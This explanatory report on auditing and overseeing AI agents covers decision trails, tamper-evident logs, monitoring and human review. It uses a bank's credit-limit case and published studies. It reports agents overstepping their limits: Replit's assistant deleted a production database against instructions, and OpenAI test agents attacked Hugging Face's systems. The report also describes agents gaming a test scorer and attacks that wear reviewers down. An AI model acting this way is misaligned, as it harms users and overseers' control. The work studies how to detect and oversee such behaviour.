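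An investigator can follow the links from the customer's limit back to version 3. She can also start at version 3 and find every run that used it after 1 June and every limit those runs produced. The last relation, which records whom an agent acts for, helps with accountability because under W3C's definition that party keeps some responsibility for the outcome of the work. The lending team therefore could not attribute the outcome entirely to the software.

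The `used` relation shows that a run took in a document, but not that the document affected the result. If a run used both versions of the policy, the graph would not show which one the model followed. Unless the graph contains every approval, a missing link to an officer's approval is weak evidence that no approval was given.

PROV gives the bank a way to describe provenance, but the bank still has to decide what to describe. Singh and colleagues expected different fields to need their own extensions. They also noted that provenance data quickly becomes too complex for many of the people who might want it. A customer may only want to know which companies handled her data, while a regulator may want much more detail.

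### Replaying a decision

A good trail lets an investigator replay the decision in two ways. Software can play back the stored outputs step by step, which helps people follow what happened but adds no new evidence. It can also run the models again on the stored inputs to test what might have caused the result.

Rerunning the scoring model should normally reproduce the score of 0.90 exactly, if the bank has kept the same version of the model and the customer's data as it was on the day of the decision. If the result differs, either the record or the stored model is wrong.

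The language model's choices vary, so the bank has to run it several times with each version of the policy and hold everything else in the trail constant. It also has to replace the account system with a dummy, or each test will change the customer's limit.

Suppose the agent skips the approval in all 20 reruns with version 3 and asks for it in all 20 with version 4. This is good evidence that the old policy caused the error, but weaker evidence that the repaired system is safe. If version 4 skips approvals with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent runs is $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ exceeds about 14%. Lowering that 14% bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs.

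Replay also depends on the model's provider. If the provider has withdrawn the version the bank used, the bank can only test its successor, which may treat the old policy differently. Since reruns cannot replace the record of the original run, the bank must also be able to show that nobody has altered that record.

### Detecting alterations with a hash chain

People who keep a decision trail may have reasons to alter it. Singh and colleagues point out that these records bear on who is responsible for harm, and that the consequences can be onerous. They add that companies also have an incentive to keep such records, which might clear them.

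A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a simple chain, the software computes the code for entry $e_i$ from that entry and the previous code:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

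The symbol $\|$ joins the two pieces of text, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose each of the nine fields is one entry, and somebody later changes "version 3" to "version 4" in the fifth. The stored $h_5$ then no longer matches the text. Replacing $h_5$ creates a mismatch at $h_6$, and so on through the last entry.

But anyone who controls the server can recompute all the codes from $h_5$ onwards in a fraction of a second, and the chain will look intact again. The bank therefore has to store a copy of the latest code where its own staff cannot change it, such as with its auditor. The last code in the recomputed chain would differ from the auditor's copy, which would reveal the alteration. It would not reveal which entry had changed unless the auditor also held earlier codes.

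How often the bank sends the latest code to its auditor also matters. If it does so every midnight, somebody could alter the 14:02 entry at any time in the next ten hours without leaving a mismatch.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with an attacker who takes over the logging machine. As *Event auditing system*, the patent on this kind of log, describes, the machine protects each link of the chain with a secret key and derives the key for the next entry by hashing the current one:

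$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

The machine erases each key after use. An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101 and cannot reverse the hash function to get the earlier keys. A trusted party that kept the first key can derive all the others and check the log. The attacker therefore cannot change or destroy the first 100 entries without detection, but can forge entry 101 and everything after it.

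Neither kind of chain shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey acknowledged that the method works only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes the log. If the bank's agent had recorded "policy check passed", a hash chain would have preserved that misleading entry.

A chain cannot show that the log is complete either. If the software never records a limit change, the next entry links to the last recorded one, leaving no visible gap. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus cites an IBM framework that ties each action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, and calls the resulting logs "tamper-proof". The term "tamper-evident", which the report uses elsewhere, is more accurate, but it applies only to entries that reached the log.

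A decision trail needs a second source to be complete. Singh and colleagues distinguish disclosed provenance, which developers program an application to report, from observed provenance, which the underlying platform captures automatically. Disclosed records contain only what the developers thought to include. Observed records are less likely to miss something, but they can be enormous and cannot capture what a member of staff was thinking.

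The bank could use both. Its agents would report the policy version and the request, while the account system would independently record every limit change. If the account system counted 1,312 changes in June and the trail contained 1,309, the bank would know that three were missing and could identify them. This check takes little effort and would probably catch more ordinary faults than the cryptography would.

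### How much of a decision current tools preserve

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined how much an investigator could recover from the traces of six widely used tools and standards: Amazon's Bedrock, LangSmith (a product for monitoring agents), Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent tools, OpenTelemetry's conventions as Google's Vertex uses them, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

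The study used a program that sorts the contents of a trace into seven properties. These include operator identity (on whose behalf the agent acted), the authorisation envelope (what it had permission to do) and the state afterwards (the condition in which the action left the system). The program then classified each property as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, absent, or hidden, meaning that the information exists but outsiders cannot inspect it. For comparison, Solozobov ran the same program on a reconstruction of a real incident at Replit, a company whose platform includes an AI coding assistant.

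| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP | Replit, from public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Part | Part |
| Policy basis | Full | Full | Absent | Full | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent | Full |
| Authorisation envelope | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent | Full | Absent |
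| Reasoning | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| State afterwards | Full | Absent | Full | Full | Absent | Part | Part |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The completeness figure counts each fully recoverable property as one and each partly recoverable property as a half, then divides the total by seven. Bedrock has six fully recoverable properties, so it scores 6/7, or 85.7%. The action was recoverable in all six cases, but the policy behind it was recoverable in only three. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a trace must contain enough to reconstruct a decision just because the trace exists.

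The percentages are a poor basis for choosing a product. Each column comes from a single handwritten example, made to demonstrate the program and filled with placeholder data. The Bedrock example scored well on policy because it included a step that named "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the same product would have scored "absent". Solozobov, who created the schema and the program, was the only annotator. The paper discloses all of this and does not rank the vendors. It leaves a test with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per tool for later work.

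The finding that reasoning was missing throughout also depends heavily on the schema, which counts only the model's own deliberation and excludes the events that some vendors describe as step-by-step reasoning. Some operators can store a model's reasoning text, so they would have more than the table suggests.

The OpenTelemetry result is easier to believe, since its conventions have no field for a policy version or an approval. A bank that uses such scores should also check which items are missing, because a trail that lacked only the policy basis would score 85.7%, as high as any tool in the pilot, but would not reveal the bank's fault.

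The Replit column shows the effect of this kind of gap after a real accident. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database, the live data behind a working service, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov reconstructed the event from public reports, mainly an entry in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The reconstruction consists of the user's prompt, the model's hidden deliberation, the command to drop the database and the resulting deletion.

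These records show what the assistant did and for whom, but they contain only part of its inputs and of the resulting system state. They do not show who had authorised it to delete a production database, which policy applied, or why it issued the command.

The user's instruction does not show what authority the assistant had, because a prompt may influence a model but does not control which commands a database accepts. The command worked, so the assistant presumably had access that allowed it. Somebody must have granted that access or left it open by default, and responsibility for the loss depends partly on who did. A field for delegated authority in the trail would have recorded the grant, and a field for approval would have shown whether anyone had to confirm the deletion.

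Replit may have had all of this in its own logs, but Solozobov's reconstruction covers only what is in the public record. Its timestamps are placeholders that show only the order of events.

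## How a record leads to intervention

A complete record of the credit-limit decision would not by itself have corrected it. A person or a program has to pick out that record, and a person has to read it and conclude that the missing approval matters. Someone with the right authority then has to restore the old limit or suspend the agent. The process can fail at any of these steps. For example, the alert might go to a mailbox that nobody reads, or to an officer who understands it but has no permission to suspend the agent.

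Suspending the agent prevents further unapproved increases, but the limits it has already raised stay in place until someone goes through the list and reverses them.

### Before, during or after the action

| Point of review | In the bank's case | Oversight tasks it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | An officer confirms any limit above £5,000 before it takes effect | Judging and intervening | It slows the work, and tired reviewers approve out of habit |
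| Monitoring during a run | Software raises an alert, or suspends the agent, when such a limit has no approval | Noticing and intervening | It catches only what somebody thought to look for, and can raise many false alerts |
| Review afterwards | An auditor goes through June's limit changes | Accounting, and noticing patterns across many decisions | The customer may already have spent the money |

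An approval step works only if something reliable identifies the actions that need approval. The bank left this to the agent, which relied on the outdated policy. The account system would be a better place for the check, because it could reject any limit above £5,000 that lacked an officer's approval, regardless of what the agent had read.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can be too slow when the agent acts quickly. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute will have taken 2,400 by the time a reviewer looks at its work two hours later. A monitor that suspends it within a minute of the first mistake leaves about 20 actions to check. The bank can't solve this by having people approve every action, because at 30 seconds per approval, one such agent would keep ten officers busy without a break.

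A two-hour delay in catching an agent's harmful action is realistic. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. OpenAI took longer to connect its own agents with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A bank can reverse an increase in a credit limit, but it can't undo a leak once people have seen the data, so late review of a leak mostly helps to establish what happened and prevent the next one.

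### False alerts and the cost of checking

Monitoring during a run is faster, but faults are rare, and this makes most alerts false. Suppose the bank's agents complete 10,000 runs and 10 of them are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It therefore raises 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, and the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 10}{0.90 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990} \approx 4.3\%$$

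At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend about 35 hours finding nine faults. She would also dismiss about 22 false alerts for every real one, which would train her to dismiss alerts.

If the monitor caught every fault, the share of its alerts that are real would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting its rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 31%. A check for limits above £5,000 without approval can do better still, because it only compares two records. If both are complete, every alert is a real breach. The bank should use exact rules like this where it can, and keep statistical monitors for faults that nobody knows how to define with a rule.

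Automated checking adds to the cost of computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, at first added 23%. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share that the light check flagged.

A second check can also reduce the number of alerts sent to reviewers. If it kept 8 of the bank's 9 true alerts and dismissed 95% of the 200 false ones, the reviewers would get 18 alerts instead of 209, but the bank would miss one more fault.

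Human review may be the hardest part to expand. Srikumar and Nguyen compare it with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. In their example, a bank uses agents to take on new clients. When software flags a possible compliance violation, someone has to work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. That takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts.

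They also consider it impractical for such a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Like Chan and colleagues, they would match the level of detail to the risk. They argue that engineering budgets currently drive these choices, but they give no measured costs for a bank.

People often object that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Restrictions only cover failures that somebody predicted, as Srikumar and Nguyen reply, but the bank's failure was predictable, and having the account system block it would have cost less than any monitor.

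### What people do with explanations

Experiments give limited support to the idea that showing reviewers an explanation helps them accept good outputs and reject bad ones. This is the usual argument for providing explanations.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles in which people classified things with or without an AI system's help. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, a comparison based on 7,706 participants, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

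Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The analysis measured only accuracy, so explanations may still be useful for other purposes, such as answering a customer's complaint.

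Accuracy can also rise for a reason that should worry overseers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or both.

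| Participants saw | Correct decisions | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The extra information appears to have made people more likely to accept the advice but no better at spotting its mistakes. Because the advice was usually right, accepting it more often raised their scores. Accepting all of it would have scored 75% on this car-pricing task, but would be useless for oversight because it would catch no mistakes.

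Explanations considered alone had a milder effect. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The separate verdicts were more harmful. When the verdicts from the photographs and specifications agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. When the two verdicts conflicted, people did not become more careful.

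In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation turns operators into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

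*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, from three controlled studies that used abstract visual puzzles and logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the logic questions, people performed better with explanations written by a language model than with any other form of support. This may be because a reader can check a written argument against the question line by line, which is much harder to do with the value of a car. When a lending officer compares a £6,000 limit with a policy clause, her task is more like the logic questions, provided that she has the right policy in front of her.

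### What people do with traces

A trace is more concrete than an explanation, but reviewers can still miss an error in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made in six attempts, was to estimate the child's price after failing to find it. Only three of those six users noticed.

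The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, though the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, as the steps of the bank's agent would have.

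The display in the third study linked the list of requirements to the full trace. Participants who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds with this new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

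The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to have met it. A lending officer's screen could easily have the same flaw if the tick beside "policy check passed" were based on the agent's own report.

Checks that pass can mislead experienced people too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

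Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A bank recruiting reviewers for this work should therefore probably put knowledge of lending ahead of experience with agents.

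A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. It fits what several people told the researchers in earlier interviews, that a failure had made them start checking again.

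The bank's fault resembles the hidden defects, because every call in the run succeeded.

### When another model does the reviewing

Many organisations have one language model check another's work because they have thousands of runs to check and too few reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the concern that a confident account of the work will fool the checking model, and found something close to the opposite.

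Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates two things that an accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. The decision criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting something. If $H$ is the share of flawed work that the overseer rejects and $F$ is the share of sound work that it wrongly rejects, then

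$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the criterion. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

Suppose one overseer rejects 84% of flawed work and 16% of sound work, and another rejects 98% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2. The first has a criterion of 0 and the second has one of about −1, which means it rejects more readily. If half the work is flawed, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. A manager who saw only these accuracy figures might replace the second overseer with a more capable model, when the problem is that it rejects work too readily.

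Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In each, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's criteria or failed exactly one, and the review that exposed the error was always shown. The recommendation came with no account of the assistant's work, a short summary, a detailed walk through each criterion, or a detailed account that also claimed the assistant had verified the criterion in question. That claim was false for the flawed recommendations. The researchers also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. Five models judged every version three times, producing 4,560 judgements, 4,551 of them usable.

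When the reviews carried no restaurant names, the pooled results were:

| Account of the work | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models caught nearly every error regardless of the claims in the account. But longer accounts made them reject more sound work, which was the only reason accuracy fell.

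The effect varied greatly between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected 58% of sound recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for Anthropic's two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected sound work (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted it (94.9), so filtering by confidence would not have removed its mistakes.

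When reviews did not include the restaurant's name, about 60% of the wrong rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Adding the name to each review eliminated that reason and cut Qwen3-Next's wrong-rejection rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. The three models most prone to the problem still rejected more sound work as the accounts grew longer, often because no review positively confirmed that a criterion was met. The equivalent in a decision trail is a label that ties each document to the decision it supports, which takes almost no effort to add.

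Chen and colleagues also calculate that among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the extra suspicion from a detailed account prevents about 7 missed errors and adds 105 false alarms. The detailed account is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the bank, only 10 runs in 10,000 are faulty. With the same error rates, the detailed account would prevent about 0.14 missed faults and add roughly 2,100 false alarms, so a missed fault would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

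The experiment does not cover the bank's fault, though. The models always had access to the evidence of the error, whereas the bank's agent never retrieved the current policy, so a model that reviewed only the trace would have had nothing to compare the £10,000 threshold with. The researchers identify hidden errors as the natural next test.

### Making approval worth something

Sandle (2026), in *Why human approval is not enough*, suggests that before setting up approval steps, organisations ask whether the reviewer can understand why the agent reached its conclusion. If she can't, her approval adds little beyond a name on the record.

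*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a lending officer asked to approve `set_credit_limit` with no further detail can't tell whose limit will change or by how much.

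But the grounds the reviewer needs to understand are sometimes outside the model. She can judge the £6,000 limit from the current policy and the customer's file, without knowing why the language model chose its steps. The case of the client whom an agent may have rejected for a discriminatory reason is harder, because she needs to know which facts actually led to the decision, and a plausible rationale could hide them.

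A reviewer can receive too many requests, even if each one is well explained. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, and its modelling, which did not involve human subjects, suggests that sending more actions to a person can make the outcome less safe. Suppose the agents make 400 requests a day, 10 of them bad. If a selective rule sends an officer 20 requests, including 8 of the bad ones, and she catches 90% of those 8, she catches about 7. If the bank sends her all 400 and fatigue cuts her catch rate to 30%, she catches 3.

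*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it. Attackers could also cause it deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

A low number of manual approvals is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. The same document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They seem to monitor the agent as it runs instead of reviewing each action before it starts, which is reasonable if they do in fact watch.

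Planting errors is one way to find out whether reviewers are watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this among its measures and also suggests tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the bank planted 30 unapproved increases in a test queue and its officers caught 21, their true catch rate would probably be between 52% and 83%. That range is wide, but without planted errors the bank would have little idea of the rate, because nobody counts the real faults that reviewers miss. Planted errors might also improve performance. In the programming study, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions did, although practice could explain some of that gain.

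The same paper recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, matching them to work they understand, and keeping the decision away from anyone who benefits from approval. If the lending team has a target for new credit, someone outside the team should review its agent's increases.

The reviewer also needs more choices than approving or rejecting an action. The Singapore Consensus describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so that the person can change the details first. With the second option, a lending officer who thought £6,000 was too much could set the limit at £4,500.

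## Whether decision trails serve oversight better than model internals

The officer can settle on £4,500 without knowing anything about the language model's activations. Many people who build and run agents conclude from cases like this that oversight depends more on good records than on knowledge of model internals. Their argument has four premises:

1. The people who run an agent can change its permissions, its data and the rules around it, but they can seldom change a model's weights.
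2. Many failures arise between components, such as a document store and a model, and not inside any one of them.
3. A deployer often has no access to the model's internals.
4. Accountability turns on who had authority and what they did, whatever a network computed along the way.

Beheshti and colleagues, nine academics and a researcher at IBM, make nearly the whole case for decision trails. They want limits on what an agent may do, approval steps and evidence of compliance, and they treat the opacity of an agent's reasoning as a reason for better monitoring and audit records. They offer arguments rather than measurements, and they also contend that their own field, services computing, should lead the work. Cobbe, Lee and Singh had already drawn the premise about accountability from administrative law in 2021.

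Some advocates of decision trails, including IBM and the vendor behind *Traccia*, have products to sell. Much of the research on model internals also comes from companies with a commercial interest, such as Anthropic and Google, which sell models and decide who may look inside them.

The premise about weights describes the bank well, and OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident gives it some support. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold without any change to the weights. But OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, so it evidently doesn't consider better instructions sufficient. A bank can change models too, by switching provider, and it needs to know something about the models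 themselves to choose well.

The outdated lending policy was certainly a fault between components. It is harder to say how common such faults are, because traces mostly record what passes between components, so people who study them will mostly find faults there. A fault inside the model appears in a trace only as an odd choice.

The bank's lack of access to the model's internals is a result of contracts and doesn't show that access would be useless. The provider could also examine its own model and give the bank the result. The premise about accountability is strongest when the bank answers to its customer, because none of its obligations to her depend on the model's activations. The premise is weaker when the bank and its provider disagree about which of them caused the error.

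### Traces compared with feature attribution

*From Features to Actions* is probably the experiment that best supports the practitioners, but it compares traces with feature attribution and does not examine model internals.

In the study's first part, two small classifiers sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT work. The researchers altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept their ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is unchanged, was 0.86 for a simple model that weighs word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The 0.86 therefore measures how stable one simple classifier's explanations were and does not compare attribution with traces.

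The second part used two agents, both running on models from 2025. One, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, attempted 50 customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench Airline benchmark. The other, running on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 then read each trace without being told the outcome and marked whether the agent had broken each of six rules. The state-tracking rule, for example, requires the agent's picture of the situation to stay consistent with what has happened, so an agent would break it by cancelling a booking and later treating it as live.

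| Rule the agent broke | TAU-bench Airline, failed runs | TAU-bench Airline, successful runs | AssistantBench, failed runs | AssistantBench, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| Act in line with the task's intent | 63.2% | 41.9% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Use tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| Choose the right tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 48.4% | 0% |
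| Notice errors and recover | 68.4% | 67.7% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Keep to the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 0% |

The paper's best-known result comes from the top row. On the airline tasks, state-tracking faults were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones (52.6% versus 19.4%). Runs without such a fault succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for runs with one, a relative fall of 49%. On AssistantBench, these faults were 0.9 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, so the pattern did not hold.

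These percentages come from few runs. The airline rates correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The first counts give a standard 95% interval of about 1.2 to 6.3 for the ratio of the two rates, without adjusting for the fact that six rules were examined. On AssistantBench, the researchers call a wrong choice of tool decisive because it occurred only in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded. If 15 of the 33 runs had this fault at random, both successful runs would avoid it about 29% of the time.

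Even a firm association would not show that losing track of the state made the runs fail. A difficult task could cause both. A longer run also gives the agent more chances to go wrong and the judge more chances to find a fault. In the row on using tools correctly, airline agents that broke the rule succeeded more often (70% against 57%), but this does not show that misusing tools helps. The researchers suggest that these errors were recoverable, or that the agents making them were attempting more complicated things.

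*From Features to Actions* acknowledges that its conclusions are mainly correlational and depend on complete traces and one model's judgement. Testing causation would require an intervention, such as correcting the agent's understanding of the situation halfway through randomly chosen runs and checking whether those runs succeeded more often than the others.

The comparison was also unfair to attribution. The researchers reduced each airline run to its six yes-or-no marks, trained a small model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP gave the most weight to intent (0.47), state tracking (0.42) and correct use of tools (0.42). It could not have found the step at which a run went wrong, because the marks did not record individual steps. The researchers also did not apply SHAP to the language model that chose the agent's actions.

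A fairer experiment would plant a known fault at a known step in many runs, then count how often trace reading, attribution to the words in the prompt and activation analysis each found that step. The study didn't test the trace-based marks this way either. It measured whether they correlated with failure, not whether they identified the faulty step.

A record of the whole run contains information about order and context that a summary leaves out, and an investigator usually needs that information.

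### Explanations written from traces

Even when the whole record is available, few people can read it. Some of the traces that Vineis and colleagues collected exceeded 250,000 tokens when combined with the instructions for explaining them. In September 2026 the team published a method that turns a trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative for users.

A language model first splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step of the agent's run, it judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the trace contains evidence for that, either in the agent's own text or in a tool's output. The model must cite a passage in the trace for each claim, and ordinary software discards claims without one. A fixed table then determines each requirement's label, which is "ungrounded" if the agent treats the requirement as settled and the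 trace has no evidence for it.

Suppose the bank requires the increase to have any approval its policy calls for. In the original run, the agent treats this requirement as settled, and the outdated policy supports that, so the label would be "externally grounded". The label fits the trace, even though the current policy requires approval. If the agent had read the current policy and gone ahead without approval, the label would be "ungrounded", so the method could distinguish the two cases. But the method takes its requirements from the user's request, and a customer who asks for £6,000 doesn't mention approval, so the bank would have to add that requirement itself.

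The team tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, and a person built a reference report by hand for 32 of them. On average, the method's reports correctly reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% for reports that the same language model wrote in one attempt using the same format. The gap is partly due to strict scoring, which counts an entry as wrong if any part of it is wrong, and to giving a small model the whole trace at once. Still, many people would explain a log by giving a language model the whole log at once.

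The score also varied by agent. It was 0.90 for the agent with the best result and 0.64 for the one whose traces didn't show explicit calls to external tools. This fits the idea that an explanation can be only as good as the record, but the agents also differed in other ways.

People rated 22% of the 23 narratives that a model had written directly from the trace favourably overall, while a model judge approved of 83%. The judge and the task differed from those in *From Features to Actions*, but the result is a reason for caution about the airline study and any other study graded by a model.

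In this work, a "faithful" explanation is one that matches the trace. It can accurately state that the agent had the policy and acted against it, but it can include the reason only if the trace contains one. That reason usually comes from the agent's reasoning text, which may omit what mattered.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the reasoning text can add. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no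 payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

The activity records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To check their coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

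Establishing the sequence of events took more work, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR reconstructed those times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. A trail that recorded the time of every action would have made the reconstruction unnecessary.

Records also linked events at the two companies, though neither company could have made the link from its own records alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident.

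The agents' motive was harder to establish. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many believed that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. They had also worked out how to derive the expected answers, but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because removing solutions from public sites would do little to stop agents looking for information about the scorer.

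An agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same log entry whether it is looking for answers or for clues about the scorer. METR's reading seems better supported for most of the period, because its report quotes reasoning in which agents discuss the scorer at length. But some of the evidence came from messages, which a good activity log would include. Even the private reasoning gives only an apparent motive, and METR could not work out why some agents held the beliefs they acted on.

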